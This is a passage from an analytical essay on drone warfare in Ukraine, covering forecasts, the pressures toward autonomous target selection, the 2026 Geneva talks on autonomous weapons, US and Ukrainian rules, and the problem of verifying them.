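Her claim still looks right when measured by weight of explosive. Molloy's figure for 2025 is more than 200,000 drones a month, which would deliver about 600,000 pounds of explosive if each carried three pounds. Ukraine's guns fired 5,000 to 7,000 shells a day in 2022. If every shell had been 155 mm, they would have delivered 3.6 to 5 million pounds a month, six to eight times as much as the drones. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and many shells were smaller.

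Drones can cause most of the casualties with a fraction of the explosive that artillery uses because a pilot steers each one towards a specific person or vehicle, while most shells don't land near anyone. Explosive weight matters more against bunkers, or when an army wants to force soldiers along a whole trench line to stay under cover for an hour. Pettyjohn wrongly treated firepower as a guide to how many soldiers each weapon would kill.

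### The forecasts so far

Some of the claims below are firm predictions, and others are only statements about what could happen. The assessments of how they have held up are based on the evidence about guidance, swarms and target selection described earlier.

| Date | Claim | Test | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Drone swarms have come to Ukraine (Schmidt, cited by CNAS) | Self-coordinating drones in regular combat | Too early |
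| February 2024 | Small drones cannot match artillery (CNAS) | Casualties and weight of explosive | Wrong on casualties, right on explosive |
| February 2024 | Armies will scale up AI drones once they work (Bendett, in Freedberg) | Use by many units | Right for the final lock onto a target, not for target selection |
| March 2024 | Lock-on software might ease the shortage of pilots (Pettyjohn) | Time needed to train | Probably right |
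| March 2024 | Lock-on software could give Ukraine a more durable advantage (Pettyjohn) | Whether Russia falls behind | No sign of it |
| March 2024 | The near absence of fully autonomous drones could change "in the next year or two" (Pettyjohn) | Use in combat | Likely use by Russia, but still rare |
| September 2024 | Ground robots will probably lead the first phase of any war (Milley and Schmidt) | A war that opens this way | Not yet |
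| May 2025 | Ukraine's goal is ten million drones in 2025 (Schmidt, at the Milken Institute) | Output in 2025 | Almost certainly missed |
| February 2026 | Technology for cheap swarms "now works" (Schmidt, in The Sociable) | Self-coordinating drones in regular combat | Not shown |
| June 2026 | Humans will supervise weapons without approving every shot (Schmidt, in Noema) | Normal practice in a major army | Open |
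| October 2026 | AI could lead battlefield decisions in 2027 (Zelensky) | Events in 2027 | Open |

Pettyjohn's forecasts held up best on the consequences of terminal guidance. In 2024 an FPV pilot needed weeks or months to become proficient, and she reasoned that software that could finish an attack would reduce the skill required. CSIS later found that soldiers could learn the autonomous features in a day at most. They still have to learn to fly the drone close enough to the target for the software to take over, so the reduction in training time is probably smaller than the difference between those figures.

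Her forecast that Russia would struggle with the same software held up less well. She thought Russia was less adept at using commercial code in weapons, but two years later the strongest evidence of drones that choose their own targets concerned Russian drones. She had described how fast each side copies the other, which should have made her more doubtful that a Ukrainian lead would last.

Ukraine almost certainly missed the ten-million goal, since Schmidt said that FPV drones would make up the vast majority of the total and Ukraine built fewer than five million of them. But he was only reporting a target, so the miss doesn't reflect badly on his judgement.

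Robots did go in first in an attack near Lyptsi only three months after Milley and Schmidt's essay, but this was a single remotely controlled assault in a war already almost three years old. Schmidt still placed the change in "the next war" when he spoke to Noema. In describing the more recent war with Iran, he discusses drones, missiles and interceptors but doesn't mention ground robots.

Most of the forecasts on both sides lack a date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. Pettyjohn gives a time frame, the "next year or two," but describes only what "could" happen, so that forecast is also hard to prove wrong. The undated forecasts about autonomy are still worth considering, but they are little help in judging when it will spread.

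### Would other armies get the same results?

Iran's drone attacks already offer some evidence that cheap, accurate weapons work outside Ukraine. Iran fired one-way drones in waves and, as Schmidt told Noema, forced the United States and Gulf states to defend themselves with expensive missiles. Even if a defence stopped 97 per cent of an attack, he said, the remaining 3 per cent could still sink a tanker, after which insurers would raise premiums and ships would change course.

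He also compared Russia's aim of building 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day with the 600 Patriot interceptors that Lockheed Martin made in a year. The comparison is a little unfair because defenders can use cheaper weapons against slow drones, including the interceptor drones that Ukraine builds.

Copying Ukraine's use of FPV drones would be harder. Neither side in Ukraine controls the air, and CNAS notes that if one did, small drones could not match the firepower of bombers. An army that expects to control the air has less need for millions of FPV drones, but it may be wrong to expect that. Pettyjohn argued in Foreign Affairs in March 2025 that the United States itself needed more low-end drones and missiles to provide mass.

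Geography also limits how far Ukraine's experience applies elsewhere. FPV drones suit a land front where the enemy is 10 or 20 km away. Milley and Schmidt wrote that to defend Taiwan, its allies would need aerial drones that could fly for longer over large stretches of ocean, along with underwater drones and autonomous sea mines. A factory that makes cheap quadcopters could not simply switch to making these.

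The speed of Ukraine's drone procurement may be the hardest thing to copy. Pettyjohn told The Cipher Brief that a Ukrainian unit had said it ordered drones no more than a week before a mission, because drones ordered earlier would probably need further changes to cope with the latest threats. Milley and Schmidt put the American procurement cycle at ten years. The US Army has begun experimenting with commercial drones in its "transforming in contact" programme, but Pettyjohn thought its smaller units were still a long way from having the drones they needed.

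Stockpiling works poorly when drones go out of date this quickly. In the Financial Times' *Europe struggles to stockpile fast-changing drones* (2026), Bob Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, warned that an army which sends only a few hundred drones at a time, and cannot modify them rapidly, "won't see great results". If a country bought a million drones this year and stored them, by next year their design would be outdated against new jamming methods.

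## Does mass production push armies to remove the human decision?

An army could build ten million drones a year and still have a person choose every target. Writers who expect mass production to change this cite pressures that grow with the number of drones, usually a shortage of pilots, jamming, or the large amount of combat footage available for training software. Schmidt adds the fear of a less scrupulous enemy, which would apply however many drones were built.

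### Too few pilots

An ordinary FPV drone needs a skilled pilot for its whole flight, and the enemy targets those pilots. Schmidt told Gardels in Noema that the drone operator is now "the highest-value target on the battlefield" and that Ukrainians value killing a Russian operator more than destroying a tank. If factories produce drones faster than armies can train and protect pilots, software will have to do more of the flying.

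Ten million drones a year is about 27,000 a day. If each pilot flew five a day, an army would need about 5,500 pilots on duty to use them all, and several times that number in total to cover rest, training and losses. Five a day is only an illustration, though it suggests that the pilot shortage would be serious but not insurmountable.

Approving targets takes much less labour than flying drones. At one minute each, 27,000 approvals would take 450 hours, which 60 people could cover in one eight-hour shift each. Finding targets in hours of video takes far longer, but recognition software can help. Terminal guidance can also fly the last stretch while a person still chooses the target. A shortage of pilots is therefore a good reason to automate flying but a weak reason to automate target selection. The exception is a large simultaneous attack, in which hundreds of drones might find targets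 within the same few minutes.

### Jamming and fibre-optic drones

Human approval may be quick, but it requires a working link to the drone. Schmidt argues that once jamming cuts that link, a drone is wasted unless it "finishes the engagement on its own", and he expects any serious army to want drones that can do so.

Terminal guidance can already finish an attack on a target that the pilot has locked, so software has to choose the target only if the link fails before the pilot locks one. CSIS put the average recognition range in combat at 1 km. The argument for autonomous target selection therefore depends on how often jamming cuts the link more than 1 km from the target, and nobody has published a figure for that.

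Many Ukrainian units have dealt with jamming by connecting the pilot to the drone with a fibre-optic cable instead of a radio. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Other units may use a smaller share, but the National Guard's main response to jamming has been a drone that a person can steer until impact. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes how pilots who still use radio have also adapted, exploiting brief openings in a "cat-and-mouse game" over frequencies.

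The cable limits how far a drone can fly. The Ukrainian company F-Drones says its light F5 flies 6 km on fibre, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*. Another manufacturer, Ukrainian Armor, claims up to 25 km for two much heavier models, according to 24 Канал's *Нові FPV-дрони "Української бронетехніки" дістають ворона на відстані до 25 кілометрів*. A longer cable weighs more, so it needs a bigger drone to carry it, and any cable can snag or break. Fibre also doesn't ease the shortage of pilots, because somebody has to fly each drone the whole way. Terminal guidance eases both problems, which helps explain why armies want it even where they have cables.

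Drones flying from Russia to Kyiv, or from Ukraine to Moscow, have too far to go to be controlled by cable. Ukraine reportedly planned to shut Moscow's airports by sending around 1,000 drones a night, according to the editor's introduction to Gordon (2026), *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*. People would have chosen the airports. The drones would then have navigated by camera, and their software would have steered them into whatever resembled a stored picture of the target.

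The argument from jamming is strongest for long-range drones like these and weaker for FPV drones, which make up most of the drones Ukraine builds.

### Training on combat footage

FPV drones send back video, so an army that flies millions of them can collect pictures of real targets that no test range could supply. Ukraine has begun to share this footage with allies. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence companies can train AI models on the footage through a Ukrainian platform called Avengers Labs. The companies can use five million frames but can't take the data out of the platform's protected system. The argument is that, with enough footage, software will become reliable enough to choose targets by itself.

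Five million frames is only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, although developers presumably take frames from many flights, since neighbouring ones are almost identical. Strike footage also mostly shows things that pilots decided to attack, so it probably contains far fewer ambulances, wounded soldiers and other things that a drone would have to learn not to attack. Old footage becomes less useful as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. No amount of footage will help when fog or darkness hides the target from the camera.

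Even accurate software can be dangerous in the wrong place. Suppose that it correctly labels 95 per cent of military vehicles and 95 per cent of civilian ones, and that it examines 1,000 vehicles in each of two places:

| Place | Military vehicles present | Military vehicles marked as targets | Civilian vehicles marked as targets | Civilian share of all marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the front | 900 | 855 | 5 | 0.6 per cent |
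| In a city | 20 | 19 | 49 | 72 per cent |

These numbers are invented, but wherever nearly every vehicle is civilian, a small error rate produces more false targets than real ones. To keep civilian vehicles below 5 per cent of the targets it identifies in the city, the software would have to label 99.9 per cent of civilian vehicles correctly. More footage would help, but it would help just as much when a person chooses the targets, so an army can benefit from it without giving up the human decision.

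### The "asymmetry of restraint"

Schmidt's most forceful argument is that if one side's drones need human authorisation for every shot and the other's don't, the cautious side "risks losing and its soldiers dying". He calls this the "asymmetry of restraint" and doubts that democracies could hold such a position for long. The argument does not depend on how many drones are produced.

The argument assumes that an army loses a lot by requiring human approval. It probably does against fast targets or under heavy jamming, but very little is lost when a pilot watching a parked lorry decides for himself. Interceptor drones offer a partial test, because they have only seconds to hit another aircraft. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, gives success rates "as high as 95%" for interceptors with AI assistance.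 It also describes a defence ministry rule that a human must verify the target in the final stages of interception. That figure is a best case, and units may not always follow the rule, but human verification has evidently not made these drones useless.

#### Poison gas in two world wars

Schmidt compares the danger to poison gas in the First World War. Before the war, European powers had promised not to fire shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany broke the taboo in April 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Britain followed only five months later, using gas at Loos.

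In the Second World War, by contrast, the armies in Europe hardly used gas against each other, although they held large stocks and Germany murdered vast numbers of civilians with it. Each side feared retaliation, soldiers had masks, and gas was awkward for an army trying to advance quickly. Japan did use gas in China, but this exception fits Schmidt's argument because China could not retaliate in kind.

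So armies can resist the pressure to match an enemy, even though Schmidt claims it was irresistible in the First World War. But the conditions that restrained the use of gas in the Second World War are mostly missing for autonomous drones. Soldiers know when they are under a gas attack, but they cannot easily tell whether a pilot or software chose them as a target, which makes a breach harder to prove and retaliation harder to threaten.

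Events so far do not look much like 1915, however. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut in 2024 with no link to an operator. According to UNITED24 Media, he said the drones hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck, and that people later flew other drones over the area to check. This is one man's account, but if it is accurate, Ukraine was using such weapons well before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

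Two years later, activists campaigning for a ban still said there had been no widespread rollout, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The delay may be due more to unreliable software than to restraint, and if so, it will not last. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

### From approving to supervising

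Schmidt expects people to move from in the loop to on the loop rather than disappear from the decision. He compares this shift to the way armies have always delegated decisions down the chain of command. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where he wants humans to stay in the loop.

This position fits badly with his argument about jamming, because a supervisor needs a link to the drone as much as a pilot does. Once a drone is out of contact, human control is limited to what its crew set before launch, such as the search area, a time limit and the permitted kinds of target. The comparison with delegation is also limited, because a lieutenant, unlike a drone, can refuse an order that no longer makes sense and can stand trial afterwards.

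Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that even the stricter arrangement works. He told UNITED24 Media that human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the AI. He is surely right about some operators, but a pilot who has watched a vehicle for ten minutes is better able to disagree with the software than someone who has to clear one of its suggestions every minute. The main damage from mass production may be that armies keep the approval step but give each person more strikes than they can properly examine.

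### Should a treaty limit these weapons?

Supporters of a binding treaty worry about accountability, misidentification and escalation. If software picks the wrong target, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame someone else. In the Zaporizhzhia case, it is unclear how much responsibility a court could assign to an operator who, by the Ukrainian account, chose only the petrol station.

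Misidentification matters most in places like the city in the table, where civilians far outnumber soldiers. On escalation, Schmidt warns that an AI in nuclear command might work "exactly as designed, with bad data, and faster than anyone can stop it". Two armies whose drones react to each other along a tense border could face the same problem on a smaller scale.

A country that is short of soldiers and fighting a larger invader has strong reason to let machines take the risks, because its own people suffer for any restraint. Hoskins, though sceptical about human checks, accepts that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". A ban that Ukraine obeyed and Russia ignored would leave Ukraine worse off.

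This is a strong argument for robots in general but a weaker one for robots that choose their own targets, because a remotely steered machine also keeps its operator out of the trench. Ukraine does not seem to regard a treaty as a threat to its survival. It was among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

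Other governments think existing law is enough. International humanitarian law already requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever the weapon. A commander who knowingly launches a drone that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier would break that law. The United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

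This approach has the advantage of not requiring a definition of "autonomous weapon", a term on which Tan (2026) finds no agreement in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. But the approach leaves open how well the software must perform and how much a commander must understand about it before launch. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there is clearly a need for clarity.

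### The Geneva talks

In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating rules. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority early in the week backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants such a treaty, but he gives the most detailed account of how the text changed. On Friday the proposed "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly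 objected to those words too, and they were gone by half past three. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may have no legal force.

ABC News reports that this work could produce an accord by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, and dismissed an American proposal to spend five years working out a mandate.

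Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. The positions of some European states are less clear. France and Germany joined a call for a strict negotiating mandate in October, but a month later the Guardian listed them among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have changed their positions, or they may have wanted negotiations without wanting a binding result.

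Presidents Trump and Xi met the same week. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks recorded this, according to Voice of America. In Geneva, the American delegation said only that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control, Bot Mutiny reports. Without a written text, neither government has committed itself to a definition of "involved", which could mean that a person approves every strike or only that a person orders the drones to launch.

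### American and Ukrainian rules

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American policy does not require a human in the loop, although even senior officers have thought it does. In 2021 an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that a person had to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong".

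The US government treats "appropriate" as a flexible term (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually by wire, so it probably does not cover a fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target.

The rules may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. Tan reports that it was due within 90 days, which meant early September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn of the risks of a rapid revision, including one that shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

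The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

On 30 September, without waiting for either text, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

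Ukraine's formal rule is stricter than the American one. Its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation, UNITED24 Media reports, but the country has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons as a whole. It is unclear how the prohibition applies to Ukraine's tests of target-selecting software in occupied Crimea. The ministry may treat tests as an exception, or practice may already go beyond what the rule allows.

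### What could an inspector check?

A guided drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a single software setting that determines whether the drone waits for a person to mark the target. An inspector could see whether a drone has a radio or a cable, but a drone with either one could still attack without waiting for approval.

Sampling would make the number of drones less of an obstacle to inspection. If one drone in every hundred carried forbidden software, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), whether the army owned a hundred thousand drones or ten million. But the inspectors would have to be able to read the software, and the army could load a different version the next day. The inspectors would also have to test the drones under jamming, because a drone of the kind Beskrestnov described might search for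 its own target only after losing its link.

Governments can test their own weapons, and the American directive requires "rigorous hardware and software verification". Such tests may catch faults, but they will not reassure an enemy. Outsiders could more easily check whether an army follows rules about use, such as a ban on sending drones into cities without a link to an operator, because they can see where a drone came down and examine the wreckage.

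The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, had no inspectors and relied on victims knowing that gas had been used against them. To know that a drone had acted autonomously, its victims would have to recover its computer and be able to read the code, as Ukrainian investigators say they did in Zaporizhzhia. An army that wanted to hide what its drones were doing could encrypt the code.
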